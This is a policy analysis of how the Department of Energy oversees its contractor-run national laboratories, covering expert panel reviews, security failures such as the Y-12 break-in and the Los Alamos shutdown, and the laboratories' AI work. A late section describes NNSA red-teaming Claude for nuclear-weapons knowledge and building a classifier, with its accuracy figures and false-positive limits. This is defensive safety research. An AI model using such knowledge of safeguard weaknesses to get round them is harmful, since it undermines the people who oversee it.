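The best known of these studies is the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), better known as the Galvin report. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary commissioned it from a task force of 23 people led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola. The task force, whose members Physics Today described as mainly corporate executives and academic scientists, took ten months to produce the report. According to Yarris (1995), in *Galvin Task Force releases findings on DOE's national laboratories*, its main message was that DOE should become a "world class customer" that pays for results without telling the laboratories how to get them.

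The task force also thought the laboratories' missions were unclear, and GAO told Congress much the same. Later arguments overstate their disagreement about this problem. According to *Fixing the National Laboratory System* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the task force wanted a government-owned corporation to manage the laboratories. O'Leary called the idea unprecedented and asked her advisers to study it further, and DOE never created the corporation.

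In 2003 another energy secretary asked a six-member Blue Ribbon Commission a narrower question about when DOE should open a laboratory's contract to competition. The members included a former deputy secretary and a former under secretary of energy. The commission met privately with the operators so the operators would speak freely, held a public meeting, interviewed officials at other agencies, and asked laboratories to list the reviews they went through.

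*Competing the Management and Operations Contracts for DOE's National Laboratories* (2003), a Department of Energy commission report, found that the criticisms of 1995 persisted and that DOE was bad at judging its operators. The department had five grades for laboratory performance, but all 78 grades it gave 13 laboratories for 2001 and 2002 were in the top two, "Outstanding" or "Excellent". The commission worried that site office officials, who worked beside the same laboratory staff for years, were in effect grading themselves.

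The commission proposed that DOE's most senior officials review each laboratory every year. An operator that had not improved after three years would get a warning, and two more bad years would lead to a competition for the contract. A consistently good operator would get a longer contract and fewer reviews. DOE later held separate competitions for Los Alamos and Livermore, as the commission had advised. Its current award-term clause, which can extend a contract to 20 years for good ratings, closely resembles the commission's scheme.

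Congress ordered the next review in response to two opposing complaints. Committee staff were unhappy that contractors had collected almost the whole fee on major projects without, in the staff's view, delivering what they had promised. The laboratory directors, for their part, had sent the energy secretary a list of 20 policies they considered burdensome. The National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit body of public management experts, carried out the review and published it as *Positioning DOE's Labs for the Future* (2013). Its researchers interviewed officials at headquarters and at nine laboratories and their site offices, and compared DOE's practice with that of six research centres sponsored by other agencies.

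The academy's panel judged that the laboratories mostly did their work well and that DOE mostly measured the right things. It supported DOE's plan to inspect less and rely more on the contractors' own controls. But it wanted each major construction project graded separately and more strictly, so that good work elsewhere in a laboratory could not hide a failure. It also asked for an outside commission on the laboratories' future, and Congress set one up a year later.

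In June 2013, three think tanks published *Turning the Page* (Stepp, Pool and colleagues, 2013) without a government commission. They were the Heritage Foundation on the right, the Center for American Progress on the left and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in between. The paper described the management of the laboratories as outdated, inflexible and poorly connected to the market. According to Physics Today's *Bipartisan report proposes changes to DOE national laboratories* (2013), it recommended less micromanagement by DOE, Congress and the White House budget office, a single under secretary for the non-weapons laboratories, and more freedom for laboratories over their research budgets. The alliance shows that the complaint was not partisan, but the paper argued for reform and did not investigate how well supervision worked.

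The think tanks' report came out the same week that the new energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, announced his own management reforms. At a U.S. House hearing the next month, members looked for changes that Congress and the administration could make together. Moniz soon put one under secretary in charge of both science and energy research, which was close to what the think tanks had asked for.

A panel that Congress created to study NNSA was much harsher. Its leaders were Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces. Their 2014 report, *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise*, concluded that the experiment of making NNSA semi-autonomous had failed. The panel blamed weak leadership and unclear authority as well as transaction-by-transaction supervision. It recommended that the energy secretary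 take direct charge again, but Congress left NNSA semi-autonomous.

A commission set up by Congress and led by Jared Cohon, a former university president, and T.J. Glauthier, a former deputy energy secretary, visited all 17 laboratories. *Securing America's Future* (2015), its final report, counted more than 50 earlier reviews over four decades. The commission argued that DOE should give the laboratories more freedom and that the laboratories should in return be more open about what they were doing. It recommended the Office of Science as a model for the rest of the department. Some of the changes it wanted came only when DOE loosened its project rules in 2025 and shortened its directives in 2026.

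### How many checks a laboratory gets

The panels' most concrete evidence is the number of reviews. In 2003 an official in Livermore's main weapons programme listed 116 reviews he had taken part in within a year. The federal site office listed 158, only two of which were also on his list. The combined total overstates federal supervision, because 39 of the official's 116 were scientific peer reviews or panels run by the University of California, which then operated the laboratory.

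The National Academy of Public Administration obtained a fuller count from Livermore for fiscal year 2012:

| Who did the checking | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| DOE's site office | More than 1,100 |
| Livermore's own auditors and assessors | 285 |
| Other outside reviewers | 100 |
| State and local governments | 30 |

That is more than four checks for every day of the year, not counting those by DOE's own safety office and the independent board that monitors nuclear safety. However, Livermore supplied the figures and had an interest in a high total. Nearly 700 of the site office's checks were walkthroughs and observations, which may have taken little time.

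The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had about 60 audits a year, and Lincoln Laboratory had about 80 from defence auditors, plus others from its own university. Their sponsors kept few or no inspectors on site and relied on general industry standards. Both sponsors and laboratories told the academy they were happy with this. The comparison is probably unfair to DOE, because hardly any of the six centres handled materials as dangerous as Livermore's plutonium.

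Budget controls are easier to criticise than safety rules because they don't protect people from hazards such as plutonium. A Sandia official told the academy that NNSA divided the laboratory's weapons money into more than 100 "funding buckets", and staff often needed permission to move money between them. DOE had spread Oak Ridge's $2.5 billion over more than 2,500 projects, 40 percent of them worth less than $50,000. One DOE field office showed that much of this division was unnecessary when it cut the buckets in its solar programme from 237 to eight.

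### DOE says what, the contractor decides how

Most of the panels propose some version of a remedy that the Blue Ribbon Commission described most clearly. DOE headquarters sets the mission, the results it expects, and a few simple measures of success. The contractor decides how to achieve them, including whom to hire, how to organise the work and which procedures to follow. DOE then judges the results and rewards or replaces the contractor. Supporters see this as a return to the Atomic Energy Commission's arrangement with its first operators.

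Separating the "what" from the "how" is difficult. The laboratory directors complained, for example, that DOE's rule on worker safety went well beyond national workplace standards without any demonstrated benefit. DOE replied that the national standards were the core of its rule, with some enhancements, and the two sides agreed to put the dispute aside. A required inspection schedule for a hazardous workroom looks like a "how" to the people who work there, but it may be part of the "what" to an official who will have to answer for an accident.

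The remedy also requires DOE to define good results in advance, which the commission found it did badly. Neither DOE nor the operators had a clear statement of who was responsible for what. Defining good results is difficult in research anyway, because a good experiment can fail. The "what" and "how" model therefore changes the demands on federal officials more than it reduces them. They would approve fewer purchases and travel requests, but they would need to know enough about the science to set a sensible goal and recognise when a laboratory had missed it.

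### How DOE would still learn of failures

If DOE stops checking individual decisions, it needs another way to find out when something goes wrong. The panels' answer is the contractor assurance system. Under the version of DOE's order that the academy studied in 2013, the process worked roughly like this:

1. The contractor writes down how it will manage its main risks, such as accidents, security breaches, cyberattacks and emergencies.
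2. Its staff assess their own work and record the problems they find.
3. Managers rank the problems by seriousness, fix them, and check that the fixes worked.
4. Independent reviewers, such as outside auditors, test whether the process is reliable.
5. Federal officials look at the same data, judge the system as a whole, and can still inspect anything that worries them.

The academy summed up the federal role in this approach as "eyes on, hands off". Laboratories that adopted the approach early gave their federal overseers considerable access. Sandia invited site office staff to its senior managers' quarterly reviews and let them shadow its internal inspections. Fermilab shared its management data with the site office on a website, and the two began to inspect buildings together.

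The officials who receive a contractor's reports also set its fee, so an operator that finds many problems may look worse than one that has not checked for them. The academy advised DOE to "trust but verify" and to be cautious because the systems varied so much. The Office of Science had arranged peer reviews of the systems at all ten of its laboratories, while NNSA had reviewed only Sandia's.

Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the independent body that monitors DOE's nuclear sites, had deeper doubts and questioned whether the weapons laboratories' systems could ever replace federal inspections. Some senior NNSA staff also thought the systems weren't ready. Even staff at the Sandia and Livermore laboratories were cautious, saying they did not intend to change how DOE supervised their nuclear facilities.

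The academy recommended in 2013 that DOE spell out what a mature assurance system must contain and how long contractors had to build one. GAO also wants a clear standard, and in August 2026 it found that DOE still had no definition of an effective system, at least for its cleanup contracts. The case for lighter inspection depends on officials being able to tell a good assurance system from a bad one, but DOE moved towards relying on these systems before it had agreed on how to judge them.

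The academy also told DOE to reconsider the skills of its site staff. Officials trained to check whether a laboratory followed a purchasing rule may not be able to judge whether its system would catch a bad purchase, which requires understanding the whole operation. An office that cuts its inspectors without adding analysts who have that understanding will be unable to do either job.

### NNSA's reform plan of 2022

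NNSA tried to act on much of this advice in the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative. In January 2022, the agency's administrator set up a small team, mainly of senior NNSA executives and federal procurement officials. The team held about 250 interviews, mostly with current and former NNSA officials and contractors' representatives, and published 18 recommendations that September.

The team's main complaint was risk aversion. Officials and contractors tried to eliminate risks instead of managing them, so reviews and approvals piled up. The team thought these reviews took a great deal of time but seldom changed the result much. It proposed letting contractors do more without prior approval and setting deadlines for headquarters, after which silence would count as consent. It also wanted to end award fees, because they did not motivate most of the workforce, and to hold fewer competitions,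 because each one occupied a laboratory's leaders for about two years.

NNSA turned the recommendations into 15 reforms and by September 2024 considered 11 of them implemented. GAO's February 2025 review pointed out that "implemented" meant only that a team had stopped doing significant work on a reform. NNSA listed its reforms on fees and contractors' pay as implemented, although it had kept award fees and its controls on pay. It feared that fixed fees would be too small to act as an incentive, and it had found it too hard to judge whether higher costs would be reasonable.

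Other changes had clearer results. NNSA cut the time it took to send approved reports to Congress by over 70 percent in two years. It also created a category of subcontracts that require only notification, though it still reviews those worth $100 million or more. At Livermore, a team that set out to simplify the contract collected more than 200 "pain points" and concluded that most came from old policies of the laboratory or the federal field office, not from the contract. This suggests that headquarters could delegate a good deal of authority without laboratory staff noticing much difference.

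GAO examined six of the 15 reforms closely because they affected several sites and involved areas on its High-Risk List. None of the six plans included monitoring of the effects on those areas. One reform was supposed to make weapons programmes more efficient by cutting federal review, but NNSA planned to measure its success by surveying participants. Officials from DOE's project management office, its internal inspectorate and the nuclear safety board said that neither the people who drew up the initiative nor the reform teams had consulted them while developing the changes.

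GAO assessed plans and documents, not later costs or safety, so the missing data do not show that the reforms did harm. But NNSA would have no good way of knowing if a reform had made things worse. It made these changes while the Uranium Processing Facility was running billions of dollars over budget. The federal project office there had concluded that too much deference to the contractor's judgement helped hide the problem. NNSA accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

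The simplest of the six reforms had the best evidence. NNSA had tested commercial building methods on non-nuclear buildings since 2019, and it used the cost and schedule data from that trial before extending the approach. It could have tested other reforms similarly, by delegating approvals at some sites first and comparing the results.

### What the panels can establish

Panels of former officials and laboratory leaders are good at describing how supervision works in practice. An auditor reading files may see ten completed reviews, while someone who has run a laboratory knows that staff answered the same questions each time. The panels could also compare many sites, which an audit of one contract cannot do.

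The panel reports are much weaker on whether less supervision would produce better science, lower costs or fewer accidents. They relied heavily on interviews, and none ran a comparison that could answer the question. Much of their testimony came from people with something to gain, since contractors would have more freedom under lighter supervision. Laboratory directors helped set the agenda at least twice, in 1995 and 2013. When Augustine led his panel, the company he had once run still operated Sandia. Thomas Hunter, one of the six members of the academy's panel, was a former director of Sandia. None of this makes the conclusions wrong, and it would be hard to find people who understood the system without having worked in it.

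Some of the evidence deserves more weight because it runs against its sources' interests. The NNSA executives who recommended giving up approval powers held those powers themselves. The Blue Ribbon Commission concluded that competition was essential, even though it heard from contractors, who had little reason to want rivals.

The panels' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. At least 12 of NNSA's 18 recommendations in 2022 closely resembled those of earlier outside reviews, possibly because the problems were real and DOE never fixed them. But NNSA's team had read the earlier reports and drew on them, so its agreement was not independent confirmation.

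The panels agree much less about remedies. The Galvin task force wanted a new corporation, the 2003 commission wanted more competition, and NNSA's team wanted fewer competitions because they were so disruptive. DOE cannot follow all of this advice, which may be one reason it has followed little of it.

### Checking transactions and checking outcomes

Auditors and experts disagree partly because they are judging different sites. The academy noted that most of the troubled construction projects congressional staff complained about were not at national laboratories, and it did not extend its advice to NNSA's production plants. GAO's worst cases are at Hanford, Y-12 and similar sites. Both groups may be right, since DOE could supervise a physics laboratory too much and a uranium plant too little.

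That explanation doesn't cover the weapons laboratories, which both groups have criticised. A better one is that supervision can be both burdensome and ineffective if it checks individual transactions instead of outcomes. Officials might check, for example, whether a contractor got approval for a subcontract or filled in a form correctly. Each check takes time, and a project can pass hundreds of them and still go wrong, leaving federal officials with plenty of records but very little idea of how the work is going.

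DOE's grades in 2001 and 2002 fit this description. The laboratories went through many reviews, but the Blue Ribbon Commission saw no clear connection between the reviews and contract decisions. The Uranium Processing Facility also fits, since its many reviews did not stop its managers from using misleading figures for years. In both cases, more reviews of the same kind would have taken even more time from the laboratories' research, and GAO would still have found that DOE did not know enough.

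The Office of Science offers some support for the alternative. In 2006 it began judging its laboratories on a few broad results instead of long lists of tasks, and GAO took it off the High-Risk List in 2009. The 2015 commission also admired it, so the auditors and the experts largely agree here. But its work is easier than NNSA's, which may explain much of its success.

Some of the disagreement is real. GAO wants independent cost estimates and outside reviews before DOE commits money, while NNSA's proposal to treat silence as consent would remove some advance checks. Advance checks make sense for decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as starting a large building, but much less sense for a routine subcontract. A rule based on how costly a mistake would be could satisfy most critics on both sides, but it would leave a lot to the judgement of federal staff. In fiscal year 2022, NNSA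 had about 1,800 federal staff to supervise about 59,000 contractor employees.

Outcomes are also a poor guide when failures are rare and very serious. A laboratory that has never had a nuclear accident may be safe or may have been lucky, and an official can't tell which from its record. The nuclear safety board's staff therefore had good reason to defend inspections of equipment and working practices. The same reasoning would apply to a laboratory guarding the weights of a frontier AI model, where theft could be the first visible sign of bad security. For work of this kind, DOE would need to test the protections directly, for example by having its own specialists try to break in, rather than wait for results or count completed forms.

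## Security and safety failures at contractor-run sites

A laboratory that examined unreleased AI models would have to keep them secret and tell the government quickly when something went wrong. DOE's contractors already have both duties for weapons designs and nuclear material. Investigators have reconstructed several cases in which contractors failed, and their accounts show in more detail than audits or cost data how a failure develops and who finds out.

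### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12 keeps highly enriched uranium in a fortified building, and in fiscal year 2012 it planned to spend about $150 million on security. The plant's operator managed and tested the cameras, alarms and other security systems, while a separate company, under its own contract with NNSA, supplied and trained the guards.

Headquarters believed that the arrangement worked. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), NNSA's site office had sent favourable quarterly reports since at least 2010. The site office drew on the contractors' self-assessments to write these reports, and NNSA used the reports to give the contractors high ratings. As a result, the contractors' claims looked to the agency's leaders like the judgement of federal officials.

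Contractor and federal officials at the site received a daily list of broken security equipment, but nobody had assessed the combined effect of the faults. The repair backlog kept growing, partly because the same maintenance workers also had to install new equipment under an $85 million upgrade. DOE required work on critical items to start within 24 hours, but Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical. One camera covering the route the activists later took had been out of service for about six months.

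In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences and reached the uranium building. Oak Ridge Today (2012) named them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli. Alarms went off at once. An officer inside the building checked with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the activists even though they were in view. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards heard hammering on the wall but assumed it was maintenance workers.

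The first guard to drive up did not notice the activists until they walked over to his vehicle and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

Two federal officials said they had not pushed for repairs because NNSA's contractor assurance system no longer let them intervene if the contractor had identified a fault and put a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look whenever an alarm sounded. One of them had instructions not to evaluate "how" the contractors did business. The expert panels recommend a very similar division between "what" and "how".

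The Y-12 officials read their authority more narrowly than they had to. NNSA had the contractual right to step in, and contractors at Pantex needed federal approval for such substitutes. But the Y-12 officials were following what they believed was policy, and the inspector general recommended that NNSA clarify their authority.

Budget pressure also contributed. In December 2011 NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller security budget, and the guard company ended its nightly interior patrols and reduced its roving ones. NNSA had also dropped plans for an extra barrier around the building. Some officials blamed the budget for that decision, and one thought the building was strong enough without the barrier.

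After the break-in, NNSA put the guards under the plant operator and ordered the operator to explain why it should keep its contract. The site repaired its cameras and began to add barriers. DOE then sent inspectors to test the improvements. One of them found a copy of the guards' written test, scheduled for the next day, in the vehicle of the guard official escorting him, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. The email that circulated the test gave no detailed instructions for protecting it, so the leak may have come from carelessness rather than cheating. But in 2004, inspectors had found that two Y-12 guards saw simulations of a performance test before taking it, and the inspectors had heard of similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s.

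The new equipment also fell short. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, quotes the inspector general's later finding that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on a system that still needed "extensive reengineering". In this case, at least, public embarrassment and plenty of official attention did not lead to a quick repair.

### Two disks that never existed

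By 2004 the University of California had run Los Alamos for more than 60 years without having to compete for the contract. It had to keep track of about 35,000 classified disks, drives and similar items, down from more than 80,000 the year before. On 7 July the laboratory reported two disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Peter Nanos, the laboratory's director, suspended almost all work on 16 July.

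Investigators eventually concluded that the two disks had never existed. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, two employees had signed an inventory sheet listing the disks but had not taken an inventory, and the laboratory fired them. No secrets had leaked, but the laboratory's records were so unreliable that it took months to establish this. That would be a serious weakness at a site that had to know for certain whether someone had copied a file.

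GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how the restart worked. Managers and NNSA officials sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a level of risk:

| Risk | Activities | Examples | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | Mostly August to November 2004 |
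| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | Mostly October 2004 to February 2005 |

Managers exempted urgent work, such as some weapons tests, which continued under special federal supervision. The last activities returned to normal in May 2005, ten months after the suspension began.

During the reviews, staff identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns and had to fix 430 of them before restarting. The laboratory reduced its classified items to 20,000 and moved them into 20 central libraries. Reportable incidents had risen from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year before the shutdown, so Nanos had reason to act even without the disks.

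Whether he had to stop everything is less clear. Nearly nine-tenths of the activities were low-risk, and the manager of NNSA's site office had earlier discussed a series of smaller shutdowns with the laboratory, without reaching agreement. The broad suspension also affected people who had nothing to do with lasers or disks:

- Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, a weapon component that needs regular replacement, because Los Alamos could not supply a part.
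- A plutonium project lost as much as 18 months, at an estimated cost of $14 million.
- International nuclear inspectors lost a training course, and some went into the field without it.
- Los Alamos flew visiting researchers home from its magnet laboratory.
- DOE told every other site with similar classified items to stop using them until it had counted them. Those sites reported costs of $13.2 million.

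Programme managers told GAO that almost all the delayed work was back on schedule by the end of fiscal year 2005, though some weapons programmes caught up by using up the spare time in their schedules.

The exact cost of the shutdown is unknown. Los Alamos estimated it at $121 million and NNSA at $370 million. Two weeks into the shutdown, NNSA told the laboratory to track the costs, but the laboratory used a formula instead of recording how people spent their time. If a unit paid its staff $10,000 a day and had restarted the low-risk 40 percent of its work, the laboratory would count $6,000 a day as the cost of the shutdown. NNSA would count all $10,000 until the whole unit was back at work, because it could not verify who was doing what. GAO concluded that the laboratory's estimate was too low, and NNSA officials said their own was too high.

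### Plutonium work stops, and a drum bursts

In June 2006, Los Alamos National Security, in which the University of California was now one of several partners, took over Los Alamos National Laboratory. In June 2013, the laboratory largely shut down major operations in its plutonium building over concerns about criticality safety, the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions that can occur when workers put too much material too close together. Most of that work had still not resumed in December 2014, according to Exchange Monitor's *Watchdog Groups Call for Major Fee Cut For Lab Contractor*.

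Watchdog groups treated the pause as a failure and cited it when they asked the energy secretary to cut the contractor's fee by at least half. Their position is fair if the contractor had let its safety programme deteriorate. But a responsible operator should stop work when it finds a weakness like this, and a contractor that expects to lose money for stopping has a reason to continue. DOE would face the same difficulty with an AI laboratory that suspended its tests after discovering a security flaw.

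A different part of the laboratory's plutonium work went wrong in February 2014. Los Alamos was packing old weapons waste into drums for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository 2,150 feet underground in New Mexico. Another contractor, Nuclear Waste Partnership, ran the repository for EM, while Los Alamos answered to NNSA, so the repository's workers depended on how a different company, under a different part of DOE, had filled each drum and described its contents.

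At Los Alamos, workers had used organic cat litter instead of mineral litter to absorb liquid in the waste. In one drum, the litter reacted with nitrate salts and heated up until the drum burst underground on 14 February. An air monitor raised the alarm. The release contaminated 21 people with low-level radioactivity, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *DOE releases Investigation of Incident at WIPP by Technical Assessment Team*. The EPA found no public health concern. The repository did not accept waste again until 2017, so other DOE sites had to store drums they had planned to send there.

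A truck had also caught fire underground at the repository nine days before the drum burst. The officials who investigated the fire judged the repository operator's maintenance, emergency preparations and contractor assurance system ineffective, along with the local federal office's oversight.

DOE did run a good technical inquiry into the drum. Scientists from several national laboratories led the team, and Los Alamos was not listed among its members. Few agencies could find that much independent expertise in-house, and DOE could investigate an AI accident the same way.

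### A computer intrusion in 2025

Cyberattacks are closer to what an AI laboratory would face. In July 2025 hackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and reached systems at DOE, including NNSA. The department said the attack affected a very small number of systems and partly credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaw.

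If that account is right, DOE did reasonably well against an attack that also hit many other organisations. But outsiders can't easily check it, because DOE published few details and had reason to sound calm. The intrusion is also weaker evidence about contractors than the older cases are, since the flaw was in a commercial product that federal offices and private companies use too.

### How supervisors came to know so little

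The Y-12 officials knew about the broken equipment but thought they lacked the authority to have it fixed. At Los Alamos in 2004, officials had the authority to act but lacked an accurate record, because someone had signed for an inventory that never took place. In both cases DOE relied on records written by contractors' staff, and more such records would not have helped.

Divided responsibility made this worse. At Y-12, the guard company raised many concerns about the $85 million upgrade and advised delaying parts of it. The plant operator's project manager decided that many of them were improvements for later. He could not tell the inspector general how many his team had dealt with by the night of the break-in. The newer partnerships might allow one contractor to host an AI model, another to test it and a chip maker to own the computers. In that case, DOE would need to decide in advance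 who had to act on a warning.

The inspector general suggested that NNSA think carefully about its efforts to reduce federal oversight of the weapons sites, particularly of security. That advice became relevant again when DOE shortened its directives in 2026.

Distant supervision is only part of the explanation. A 2001 report to Los Alamos managers described employees who saw safety and security rules as an obstacle to their science. Laboratory officials told GAO that staff knew the rules but thought them too cumbersome. Inspectors who visit more often may catch some of this behaviour, but they probably can't change the attitude behind it.

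### Fees, fines and new operators

DOE did punish these contractors, and the penalties grew considerably between the two Los Alamos failures.

| Operator and fiscal year | Fee received | Share of the maximum lost |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Los Alamos, 2004 | $2.9 million of $8.7 million | 67 percent |
| Los Alamos National Security, Los Alamos, 2014 | $6.25 million of $63.4 million | 90 percent |
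| Nuclear Waste Partnership, waste repository, 2014 (four award criteria) | $1.02 million of $2.05 million | 50 percent |

NNSA (2005) described the 2004 penalty as the largest fee reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory, but the $5.8 million that the university failed to earn was less than 5 percent of the lower estimate of the shutdown's cost. The government paid nearly all of that cost. NNSA disputed only $14.3 million, which GAO thought reasonable because the contract allowed safety shutdowns and NNSA's staff had taken part in every key decision.

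DOE had already announced in 2003 that it would open the Los Alamos contract to competition because of earlier weaknesses in the laboratory's business practices. The new contract's maximum annual fee was $53.4 million to $79.7 million, depending on the winning bid, or six to nine times what the university could have earned. Seventy percent of the fee depended on performance. NNSA could therefore withhold much more money for poor performance, but it had to pay the larger fee in normal years.

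The contract also let the operator qualify for an extra year with a score of 85 percent, whereas Sandia's operator needed at least 90. GAO objected, saying DOE should reserve extra years for outstanding work, and DOE generally agreed.

NNSA used its new power after the drum burst. It declared a "first-degree performance failure" and cut the contractor's fee by $57 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). It also took a year off the contract, moving the end date to 1 October 2017, as Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015) reported. A lost year at the same rate could have cost the company another $63 million. But the next operator, Triad, did not take over until November 2018, so Los Alamos National Security stayed about a year past the shortened end date.

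DOE treated the repository's operator more leniently. It rated the operator's environment, safety and health performance "Satisfactory" for the year of the fire and the release, and paid it half the money available for that criterion, according to the department's *FY14 Fee Determination Scorecard*. The operator had not packed the drum, but the rating is hard to reconcile with investigators' findings on its emergency preparations.

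The evidence from Los Alamos suggests that changing operators did not solve the problem. In October 2006, four months after the new operator took over, police found more than 1,000 pages of classified documents that a contract worker had taken from the laboratory. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) calls this the latest in a series of security incidents over almost a decade. NNSA imposed a $3 million civil penalty on the university and settled for $2.8 million, Fox News (2015) reported. The plutonium shutdown and the drum incident also happened under the new company. DOE later gave the cleanup of old waste at Los Alamos to a separate contractor, and a training breakdown stopped that work in 2023.

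Y-12 also got a new operator, Consolidated Nuclear Security, in 2014, but NNSA had opened the contract to competition before the break-in. The company's unreliable figures later hid the size of the overrun at the Uranium Processing Facility.

A new operator may have prevented failures that would otherwise have happened, and no comparable site kept its old operator, so this can't be checked by comparison. But most of the staff stay when a contract changes hands, and at Los Alamos the University of California stayed too, as a member of both companies that later held the contract. If the failures come from the staff's habits or DOE's own supervision, replacing the contractor leaves the main cause in place.

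### Failures that became public

These cases are famous because they went badly, and there is no count of the thefts, intrusions or accidents that DOE's contractors prevented. The contractors handle nuclear material at many sites every day, so a few failures over 20 years cannot show how often protection fails. The damage could also have been worse. The activists never got inside the uranium building, and the missing disks held no secrets.

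The cases also do not show that private AI developers would protect their models better. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The company told its employees but did not inform the public or the FBI. Inspectors and auditors publish much of what they find about DOE's contractors, so counting known breaches would make AI companies look safer than they are.

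## The laboratories' own record on AI since 2023

DOE's laboratories have tested AI companies' models for dangerous knowledge, used those models in research, and started to build a national platform for AI in science. Most of this work began in 2024 or later, so there are many announcements and few results. Most of the figures come from DOE or from companies that work with it.

### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

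The best-documented test is NNSA's work with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A private company can't easily find out whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the knowledge needed to judge the answers is classified, but NNSA has that knowledge. The two began assessing Claude together in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment "red teaming" the models, or trying to get dangerous answers out of them.

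They then developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate suspicious conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed the company's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
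3. Anthropic used NNSA's examples to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked the results against the expected answers. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the test.

The artificial prompts avoided a secrecy problem, since NNSA could not share everything it knew and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to 21 August 2025, about 16 months after the partnership began. By then Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic.

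In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. FedScoop, a government technology trade site, reported that the test used more than 300 prompts.

The perfect score on harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it looks because the test included only about 80 of them. The three percentages are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the 300 prompts were harmful. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts would make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45 percent of the time.

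An error rate of 1 percent would matter a great deal in real use because nearly all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. If 100 in every 100,000 conversations were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

Once the classifier was running, Anthropic found that it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, though a tester writing deliberately alarming prompts is probably easier to catch than a careful weapons designer.

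NNSA was useful here because it has classified knowledge from the weapons programme. That knowledge would also be useful for some other work, such as testing whether a model helps with uranium enrichment, but NNSA has no classified knowledge that would help test whether a model deceives its developers.

The project is weaker evidence of oversight. NNSA checked the classifier on artificial prompts, but the public information about its performance on real conversations comes from Anthropic. The company also decided when to deploy it and on how much traffic. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could choose to copy it. Such voluntary arrangements can work well when a company is willing, but this one doesn't test what NNSA would do if a company refused to cooperate.

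The laboratories have done other work on testing. Oak Ridge opened a Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research in 2023. In November 2024 the Commerce Department announced a taskforce to test AI models for national security risks, with DOE and ten of its laboratories among the members. Commerce's AI Safety Institute, which led the taskforce, has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models with their developers. Commerce's decision to include the laboratories shows that it valued their expertise, but it is not evidence of how good their tests are.

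Expanding nuclear testing would require weapons experts, whom NNSA also needs for its main job. The White House's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* requested $3.6 billion more for nuclear security and called producing the nuclear deterrent NNSA's most important mission.

### Company models inside the laboratories

The laboratories have also become customers of AI companies. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the three weapons laboratories share. That July, Livermore made Claude available to roughly 10,000 staff.

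Agreements multiplied with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in late November 2025. By the end of December DOE had announced 24 companies as collaborators, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia among DOE's partners. In May 2026 MeriTalk reported another partnership, with Reflection AI, that covers national security programmes as well as science. In August DOE invited applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative, according to its web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025), which it keeps up to date.

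DOE signed agreements with 24 companies in little more than a month, which is fast for any government department and very fast for one whose contract awards often run late. But the companies had good reasons to sign, because a national laboratory is a prestigious customer and its scientists can show what a model can do. These agreements also commit DOE to much less than a contract to run a site does, so they are weak evidence of how well it handles the kind of large purchases that have gone wrong.

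It is also hard to tell what the laboratories have gained. The number of staff with access to a model doesn't show how many use it or whether their research improves. Scientists at a weapons laboratory may have good results that they cannot publish.

### Deadlines in the executive order

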